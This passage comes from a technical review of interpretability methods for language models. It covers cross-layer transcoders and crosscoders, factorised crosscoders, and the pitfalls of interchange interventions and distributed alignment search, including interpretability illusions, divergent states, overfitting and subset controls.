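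The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It uses the length of all a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one, so giving an active first-layer feature another decoder vector increases the penalty less than activating a new feature at the second layer. Summing the lengths of the decoder vectors, as Lindsey and colleagues do, would remove this advantage, but a reader who tried it in transcoders for the Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active features were distributed over layers.

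Interchange interventions on the real network can detect the missing step. If only the first pair differs in the base input and both pairs differ in the source input, copying the first-layer neurons for the second pair from the source to the base makes the second layer output "true". A constrained patch that covers both layers can't detect the step, because it also writes the final value and would give the predicted output even if the second layer ignored the first.

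The evidence from language models is less direct. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from features in layers 0 and 1 of the cross-layer transcoder, while in per-layer transcoders the features' influence grew steadily with depth. Both results fit the shortcut explanation, but they come from a one-week research sprint, and nobody knows the true circuits of these models.

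### What decoder norms can hide

Minder and colleagues show that the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, a natural guide to which layers belong to the feature, can mislead when a crosscoder compares two models instead of several layers. They trained crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, so each feature had one decoder vector per model. If the vector for the base model has almost no length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

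They identify two ways in which the penalty on decoder norms can produce this result falsely. If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its decoder vector there to zero, which leaves the concept in the reconstruction error. They call this complete shrinkage. In the other case, latent decoupling, the base model has the concept, but other features reconstruct it. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because one shared feature costs exactly as much as two separate features with the same activation $f$:

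$$f\big(\lVert d^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert+\lVert d^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert\big)=f\,\lVert d^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert+f\,\lVert d^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert.$$

To detect both problems, they calculated how much each feature's chat direction would have to be scaled to fit the base model's reconstruction and its error. A feature truly specific to the chat model should need a scale near zero. Most of the 3,176 features that had looked specific to the chat model failed this test.

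They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of the most active features per token and does not separately penalise decoder norms. Two separate features now take up two of these active places where one shared feature would take up one, so training favours the shared feature. With this crosscoder, the norms became informative. They took the 3,176 features that ranked as most chat-specific by norm. Adding the top half of these to the base activations reduced the distance from the chat model's output by 50% on the early tokens, compared with 6% for the bottom half.

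The same algebra applies to a crosscoder over layers. Under the original penalty, one feature that spans four layers incurs the same penalty as four single-layer features that fire together, so only the limited size of the dictionary pushes training toward the joint feature. Complete shrinkage could also remove a feature's decoder vector at a layer where the variable is weakly present. An intervention would then leave the base value in place at that layer, where later attention heads could read it. Minder and colleagues demonstrated these artefacts between models at one layer, so we don't yet know how often they occur between layers.

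### Factorised crosscoders with masked layers

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found a different problem with norms across layers. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma-2-2B. To measure how many layers a feature depends on, they set one layer at a time to zero at the encoder's input. If $S_k^\ell$ is the average relative change in the activation of feature $k$ when layer $\ell$ is missing, the functional coherence is

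$$c_k=\frac{\sum_\ell S_k^\ell}{\max_\ell S_k^\ell}.$$

With eight layers, the ratio ranges from 1, when only one layer matters, to 8, when all matter equally. In Pythia-410M, it averaged about 2 for ordinary crosscoder features. The same ratio computed from decoder norms was above 7, which would suggest that nearly all layers contribute.

Demou and colleagues' conclusion that a typical feature models information from just two layers is stronger than the measure supports. A feature that draws on all eight layers still scores about 1.9 if removing one layer changes its activation by 80% and removing each of the other seven changes it by 10%. More importantly, the measure concerns what the encoder reads, while an intervention writes through the decoder. If a variable persists in the residual stream, reading one layer may be enough to determine its value at all eight. A feature in a weakly causal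 crosscoder reads one layer by design, so it would score 1 however many layers it wrote to. Low functional coherence is therefore a reason for caution about how the dictionary recognises a feature, but testing which layers the network uses requires intervening on the network.

Their alternative, the fmxcoder, makes two changes. An ordinary crosscoder learns the vectors for each layer independently. The fmxcoder builds them from shared parts, using a factorisation called a tensor ring. Entry $j$ of the encoder vector of feature $k$ at layer $\ell$ is

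$$e_{\ell,k}[j]=\mathrm{Tr}\big(A_j\,B_k\,C_\ell\big),$$

where $A_j$, $B_k$ and $C_\ell$ are small matrices and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. All features use the same matrix $C_\ell$ for a given layer. For Gemma-2-2B, it has 32 × 12 entries, so everything that distinguishes one layer from another in the encoder comes from 384 numbers per layer. The decoder has its own factorisation of the same kind.

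The other change, layer masking, hides each layer from the encoder with 5% probability during training, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct it. A feature that reads from only one layer fails whenever that layer is missing, so training favours features that can read from several.

The results for Gemma-2-2B show what each change contributes. The probing score measures how well the single best feature identifies a category, such as a review's sentiment, on average over six tasks. Higher scores are better.

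| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Probing score |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer sparse autoencoder | 1.58 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 3.29 | 51.2 |
| fmxcoder without masking | 2.03 | 81.9 |
| fmxcoder with masking | 2.07 | 73.0 |

Across the four models, Demou and colleagues report probing scores 10 to 30 points higher than those of ordinary crosscoders, and about twice the functional coherence, but no single version achieves both. The gains of 10 to 30 points come from the version without masking, while the masked version gains about 6 to 24 points. Functional coherence increases only when masking is combined with the factorisation.

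GPT-4o-mini judged that 3,319 of the masked fmxcoder's features for Gemma-2-2B expressed a meaningful concept, compared with 405 for the ordinary crosscoder. Features with high functional coherence responded to groups such as US states and cities or words for companions, while those with low coherence responded to digits and punctuation. Each main result comes from a single training run, and none of the experiments changes a feature inside the language model. The experiments show that the features are easier to read and recognise, which makes them better candidates for an intervention but doesn't predict what the intervention would do.

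### Are features better units than sites?

The main argument for using features is that one dictionary can serve many variables. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and Demou and colleagues trained their fmxcoder for the same model in 42 hours. DAS would take longer than either, needing 21 days for single sites alone on the multiple-choice task. A trained dictionary also gives each feature a direction at every layer it covers, so testing a feature requires no further training.

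The experimenter still has to find the right features. If an average of 64 features are active per token, as in the fmxcoder, at most about 128 are active at each position across the base and source runs. For 60 positions, this gives up to 7,680 candidates and about 29 million pairs. The residual stream has only 1,560 sites and 1.2 million pairs, but each candidate feature already includes a direction and a set of layers. PLOT's proposal to match variables to transcoder features could narrow the list, but it has the same limits as other rankings based on individual effects.

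Representing a variable may well take several of these features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. They handle this splitting by grouping related features by hand, and found no automatic method that worked for all the groups they needed. Intervening jointly on a group raises the earlier questions again, because the effects of its features may not be additive.

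A deeper objection is that dictionaries are trained to reconstruct activations with few features, regardless of the role a variable plays in the computation. A feature can closely track the correct option while the network uses another direction to determine the answer. Results from Chang and colleagues suggest a mismatch even in single layers, where masks trained on sparse autoencoder features gave lower interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) than masks trained on principal components.

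Giving a feature the same index at every layer doesn't guarantee that it has the same meaning throughout. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) reports that shared feature indices were not enough to recover meaningful relationships between layers. Its method links features in neighbouring layers and can follow them as they change. In GPT-2 Large, a feature for positive evaluations kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, while a feature for speech split into one for content and one for attribution. If features split and merge in this way, a single crosscoder feature may be too rigid to represent a variable that changes form between layers.

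A direct test would measure IIA for crosscoder features, but a short search found no published experiment that does this. The multiple-choice task would be suitable, with swaps at the option letters, because the choice of layers can matter there. Attention would have to be recomputed after the swap, and the features would keep their actual values from the source input. The experimenter could compare three swaps at the same positions and layers: the selected features, all features, and the reconstruction error alone. If swapping all the features failed and swapping the error succeeded, the dictionary would have missed the variable. If swapping the selected features at one layer worked as well as swapping them at all the layers, using features that span layers would have added nothing to the intervention.

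## What a successful joint intervention does and does not show

Suppose an experimenter swaps five sites together and the network gives the predicted answer on 95% of new input pairs. It is tempting to conclude that the network holds the variable at these five sites. But as Chang and colleagues point out, a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) supports the proposed correspondence only on the pairs tested, and doesn't by itself establish an exact abstraction. The conclusion needs at least five further premises:

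1. The test pairs vary the other variables in the high-level model as well as the target.
2. The swap puts the network into a state that some input could produce.
3. The swap changes the output through the mechanism the network normally uses.
4. The alignment method was not so flexible that it would have succeeded on any network.
5. No smaller set of sites does as well.

Each of these can be false while IIA stays high.

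### Pairs that change more than the target

Consider a network that reads two digits, $X$ and $Y$, and prints them as a two-digit number. Suppose the set of sites hypothesized to hold $X$ is too wide and holds both digits.

| What differs | Base | Source | Predicted output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only $X$ | 37 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Both digits | 37 | 52 | 57 | 52 |
| Only $Y$ | 37 | 32 | 37 | 32 |

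If all the test pairs differ only in $X$, the set scores 100%. If the experimenter draws both digits at random, base and source share the same $Y$ in one pair out of ten, and the set scores 10%. Joint interventions are especially prone to this error because each added site can bring in another variable. In the extreme case, the sites form a separating set, which always produces the source's answer.

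Pairs that differ only in $Y$ isolate the fault. The RAVEL score averages results on these pairs with results on pairs that should change the target. A swap that exchanges everything and a swap that does nothing would both average 50%, so it is better to report the two results separately.

It can be hard to see which variables a pair of prompts holds fixed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies how GPT-2 small represents the position of the repeated name in the indirect object task. Its paired prompts contain the same two names in opposite orders, such as "Mary and John" and "John and Mary", and then repeat one of them, here "John". The right answer to both is "Mary", but swapping the position should make the model answer "John". A set of sites that copies the source's whole computation would therefore fail. But both prompts repeat the same name,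 so these pairs can't show whether the swapped sites also hold that name's identity. Testing this requires sources with other names.

### States that no input produces

An interchange intervention copies values the network has computed, but the combination of values from two runs may be new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a class of inputs whose internal states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is $\sqrt2\,r$ from the origin and so outside the disc. They prove that every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes contains some pair of states with this problem.

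In language models, three methods also produced vectors that differed from natural ones by more than natural vectors differ among themselves: adding the mean difference between two groups of inputs, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that learns the size of the subspace. Some divergence is harmless, so this doesn't show that the conclusions of such experiments are wrong.

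Let $\psi$ be the part of the network above the intervention and $X$ a set of vectors it may receive. A shift $v$ has no effect on the output if it belongs to

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi,X)=\{v:\ \psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for all } x\in X\}.$$

Suppose later layers use only the sign of a coordinate. Replacing a value of 1 with 3 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. This doesn't weaken a claim about what $\psi$ computes as a whole, but it can undermine a claim about one layer inside $\psi$, because that layer's values may change.

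To show harmful divergence, Grant and colleagues construct a network that assigns an input to class A if any of its three hidden units is active. Natural inputs from class A activate only the first or second unit, and those from class B activate none. Adding the mean difference between the classes to the two class B vectors makes the network assign both to class A, as intended. But one of them now activates only the third unit, which no natural input activates. An experimenter who looked only at the output would count this as a success.

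Some side effects appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a natural input produces a third class, C, only when a context value exceeds 1.25. After the intervention, a context value of 0.75 is enough to produce C for one of the vectors. Tests with smaller context values would not detect this change.

The proposed remedy adds a term to the DAS training loss. For each swap, Grant and colleagues average natural vectors that have the variable values the swap should produce. With $\hat h$ for the modified vector and $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$ for this average, the added term is

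$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}=\tfrac12\lVert\hat h-h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{\mathrm{CL}}).$$

In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, giving this term a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training with only this term, restricted to the causally relevant subspaces, reduced the distance between natural and modified vectors from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. The resulting alignments also transferred better to classes outside the training set.

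Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence doesn't rule out an active hidden path. The target can also be unnatural, since it is an average. In their three-unit network, the average of the two natural class A vectors activates none of the units, so the network doesn't assign it to class A, and a swap that reached this target exactly would fail.

Joint interventions can reduce or increase divergence. If two sites hold copies of the same bit, natural inputs set them to (0, 0) or (1, 1). Swapping one site can produce (1, 0), which no natural input produces, and swapping both restores a natural state. But if one site depends on another, overwriting both can break the relation between them. In the earlier toy network where site B holds $b=a+c$, the joint swap gave $a=3$ and $b=10$ while $c$ stayed at 5, although no input with $a=3$ and $c=5$ gives $b=10$. Each further site taken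 from the source can break another relation with the parts that keep their base values. Overwriting an entire layer leaves no mixture of source and base values above it, but makes the test trivial.

To detect broken relations, the experimenter has to compare the combination of values across all the sites with the combinations that occur naturally. In the state (1, 0), each bit has an ordinary value, so checking one site at a time would find nothing wrong.

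### Effects through a dormant path

Even a swap along a single direction can work for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its hidden vector is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2+h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping the third unit changes the output to 5, as expected. Swapping instead along the direction $(0.71,\ 0.71,\ 0)$, which combines the other two units, changes the hidden vector to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2\times2+1=5$. This swap reads the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and writes part of it to the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the network's own computation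 uses only the third unit.

In GPT-2 small, the hidden layer of each MLP has 3,072 neurons, which the output matrix maps to only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the name's position in the MLP of layer 8, although earlier research had found no significant role for this MLP in the task. They then removed the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero and repeated the swap.

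For comparison, the same test was run on a direction in the residual stream after layer 8. Every subspace there can affect some later component, so the test removed the part of the direction that does not directly affect where the three name mover heads attend. A fall of more than 100% in the logit difference means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Swap at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed as intended |
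|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's hidden neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual-stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part that can't influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole MLP layer slightly favors the right answer. The residual-stream direction has neither problem. The illusion also appears with 100-dimensional subspaces, and Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the illusory directions changed the answer, but removing the part that can't influence the output by itself eliminated the effect.

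Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects good directions. In the toy network, they apply it to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will often include some of this variation.

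The general point is sound, but this example depends on the length of the shortened direction. Wu and colleagues leave it at 0.45 and say that rescaling it to length one would make the loss even larger. But an ordinary swap along the rescaled direction, $(0,\ 0.89,\ 0.45)$, gives exactly 5. The illusory direction shortens to the same vector, so it also gives 5. The toy network's output depends on only one direction, so with rescaling, every direction that has any effect passes the test. GPT-2's MLP has up to 768 directions that matter, so the result there isn't automatic, and the toy example doesn't show how reliable the test is for GPT-2.

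Wu and colleagues also question whether the intervention succeeded at all. To them, an IIA of 4.2% or less in a model that solves 91.6% of the problems looks like a failed alignment. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same signal, and that three components with an effect of about 50% each would together reliably change the answer. This makes the illusion more worrying for joint interventions. They expect to find illusory directions in every MLP layer between two components that communicate the variable through the residual stream. A search over several layers could combine these directions and reach a high IIA even though the network normally uses none of them.

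Wu and colleagues disagree more deeply with Makelov and colleagues about what counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues think the toy network copies its input in two ways, like the formula $x-x+x$, and that both are facts about the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between illusory and faithful directions is artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer turns the illusory direction into the faithful one. But they argue that doing the same in GPT-2 would require mixing the MLP with the residual stream.

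Checking which components write to and read from the direction helps even if this question stays open. Makelov and colleagues calculated which change in the residual stream most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the names. That change had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that DAS found, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also found that the S-inhibition heads, which earlier work had identified as the source of the position signal, write to the DAS direction. A joint intervention needs such checks at every site, because one faithful site could produce most of the effect and hide several illusory ones.

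### Alignments that can fit anything

DAS restricts itself to linear subspaces, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction almost every network can match almost every algorithm. The experimenter applies an invertible function to each layer, swaps some of the new coordinates, and applies the inverse. A function that makes all such swaps match the algorithm exists under five assumptions:

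- The set of possible inputs is countable, which holds for text.
- Different inputs always produce different vectors at every layer.
- Every layer has, for each possible output, some vector that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons in a suitable order to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

We can think of the function as an enormous lookup table. Each vector identifies the input it came from, so the vectors involved in a swap are enough to look up a vector that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. The algorithm's steps take place in the table, and the network only has to output the result.

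Sutter and colleagues also came close to this in practice by training invertible neural networks as alignment functions for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The variable was the order of the names in an indirect object task. These functions reached nearly perfect IIA on randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task. With linear functions, IIA instead rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, although it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy.

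They call the resulting choice a dilemma. A linear method may miss variables that the network stores in a nonlinear form, but a sufficiently flexible method may find variables that aren't there. The theorem is less damaging if we require the alignment to work on inputs it wasn't trained on. When the training and test prompts had no names in common, the nonlinear alignment scored poorly. The proof shows that a suitable function exists, but not that one learned from some inputs will work on others.

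Adding sites gives even a linear method more freedom. Choosing an $r$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional vector involves $r(d-r)$ free numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, where $d=2304$, the count develops as follows:

| Swap | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| 16 dimensions at one site | 36,608 |
| 80 dimensions at one site | 177,920 |
| 16 dimensions at each of five sites | 183,040 |
| 80 dimensions of five sites rotated together | 915,200 |

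Five separate sites offer about as much freedom as one site with five times as many dimensions. Rotating the sites together, which is possible if they are in the same layer, multiplies that freedom by five. The experimenter can also choose among about ten trillion sets of five sites in a 40-token prompt, but this choice is equivalent to only 43 yes-or-no decisions. Most of the risk of overfitting comes from fitting the directions, which a joint swap of full vectors does not require.

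These counts don't predict how much the search will overfit. The most direct check is to repeat the whole search on an untrained network with the same architecture, sites and subspace sizes. If this also produces a high IIA, the original result reveals little about the trained network. The test inputs should also contain names, letters or other values that were not used in the search. The same caution applies to methods that choose token pairs, since some of HyperDAS's degenerate pairings reached high training accuracy.

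### Smaller sets and random sets

If one of the five sites is enough, the success of the joint swap is no evidence that the variable occupies all five. A subset test checks this. For a set of sites $C$ and a tolerated loss of accuracy $\epsilon$, the set passes if

$$\mathrm{IIA}(T)<\mathrm{IIA}(C)-\epsilon\quad\text{for every non-empty } T\subsetneq C.$$

Five sites have 30 nonempty proper subsets, and ten sites have 1,022. In a DAS experiment, training new directions for each subset is fairest, because the original directions may work only in combination.

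Removing one site at a time would take less compute, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose a set contains one site that holds the variable and two sites whose binding IDs have to match. The joint swap works because it changes both IDs together. Removing either of these two sites from the set creates a mismatch and the swap fails, so both seem necessary. If we remove both, the swap works again, which shows that the first site is enough.

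Passing the subset test doesn't show that the set is complete. In the network that follows the majority of three copies, any two copies pass. An experimenter should look for other sets that pass, and in this network that search would reveal all three copies.

A second control compares the chosen set of sites with random sets. The random sets should have the same number of sites of each kind, in similar layers and token positions, with the same total number of swapped dimensions, and go through the same training and testing. If random sets do nearly as well, the particular sites don't matter much, and the result may reflect only how much of the network the swap replaces. The comparison is still unfair if the chosen set is the best of thousands and each random set is a single draw. To correct for this selection bias, the experimenter can run the same search within random pools of sites and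 compare the best set from each search on new inputs.

### Alignments that hold for some inputs

An average IIA of 78% could mean that swaps are slightly unreliable on all inputs or that they work perfectly on some and fail on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, distinguish these cases with a graph. Each input is a point, and a line connects two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then search for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to each group.

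They tested this on GPT-2 small after training it to evaluate

$$o_5=(o_1\land o_2)\lor o_3,$$

where each of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ is true half the time. DAS found a site that seemed to hold the final result $o_5$, with an IIA of about 0.78. The graph divided the inputs according to whether $o_1\land o_2$ was true. Where it is false, $o_5$ is simply equal to $o_3$, so a site that holds only $o_3$ can pass for one that holds $o_5$. We can check this explanation by calculation. If the three values are independent, swapping only $o_3$ gives the predicted answer in 13 out of 16 random pairs, or 81%, close to the measured figure.

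Li and colleagues tested the hypothesis that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct retrieves an item from a list by its position. The interchange intervention worked for prompts that asked about the first three groups or the last of ten, which fits the earlier finding that the positional signal is weak in the middle of the list. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 90% on new inputs selected by a classifier based on the group number, and 98% on those selected by a classifier based on sparse autoencoder features. The model's internal state is therefore a better predictor than the group number of where the hypothesis holds.

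Success within a group can also be trivial. In Llama-3.1-8B, an attempt to swap the language spoken in a city had an overall IIA of only 14.3%, but about 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. If both cities have the same language, the predicted answer doesn't change, so a swap that does nothing will pass. These groups therefore provide almost no evidence that the subspace represents language. In the logic task, $o_5$ is always true where $o_1\land o_2$ is true, so success within that group is trivial too. Success is more informative in the other logic group and in the list experiment, because the variable takes different values there.

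A joint intervention can also succeed because different sites determine the answer for different inputs. Suppose site A determines it for half of the inputs and site B for the other half. Each site alone scores 50%, both together score 100%, and the set passes the subset test. No single input needs both sites, so this isn't one distributed representation in the usual sense. The scores are the same as in the earlier network with two copies, where the output is 1 if either copy is 1, but in that network A and B succeed on the same pairs, while here they succeed on complementary ones. Reporting each subset's results separately for different kinds of input would reveal this.

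### One concept or several?

Even if all five premises hold, it isn't clear that a set of sites represents a single concept. In the logic task, Li and colleagues found one site that holds $o_3$ and another that holds $o_1\land o_2$. Swapping both should set $o_5$ to its source value every time, but swapping only one would not. This result would support the claim that the two sites together hold $o_5$, although each holds something different.

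On one view, a successful joint intervention shows that the sites together represent the variable, because only causal role matters. A high-level variable is defined by what determines it and what it affects, and the definition of an alignment doesn't require its sites to resemble each other. A computer program can store one number partly in one memory location and partly in another, and we still call it one variable. This view also explains why the test uses interventions. If changing the sites always has the same effect as changing the variable would, then on this view nothing more is needed for the sites to represent it.

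The objection is that this view counts too many things as concepts. Any collection of quantities that jointly determines an answer can count as one variable if the high-level model has a variable for the answer. Two separate mechanisms that happen to agree on the test inputs could also pass as one. A stricter view therefore requires a later component that reads from all the sites and uses them for the same purpose. The check against the name movers' attention applies a version of this requirement to a single site. For several sites, an experimenter would check whether the same heads or MLPs respond to the swapped direction at each one.

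Taken literally, the requirement excludes too much. An attention head reads earlier tokens only at its own layer, so a network that needs a variable at layers 5 and 20 may have a separate reader for each. If both readers treat the same value in the same way, it would be odd to say that the network has two concepts. It seems more reasonable to require that the readers respond alike, even if they are different components. The literal requirement also can't settle the logic example, because whatever combines $o_3$ with $o_1\land o_2$ is a common reader of both sites.

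An intervention with two sources can provide better evidence in such cases. The experimenter copies one site from the first source and the other site from the second. If no single input produces this mixture, only a hypothesis with two variables predicts the output. For example, if the logic network takes $o_3$ from one source and $o_1\land o_2$ from another, its output should be true whenever either copied value is true. If the network matches this prediction for all combinations, the two sites hold variables that can change independently, even though together they determine $o_5$. If the sites instead hold copies of one value, sources with different values create a conflict that never arises on natural inputs, and the result depends on how the network resolves it.
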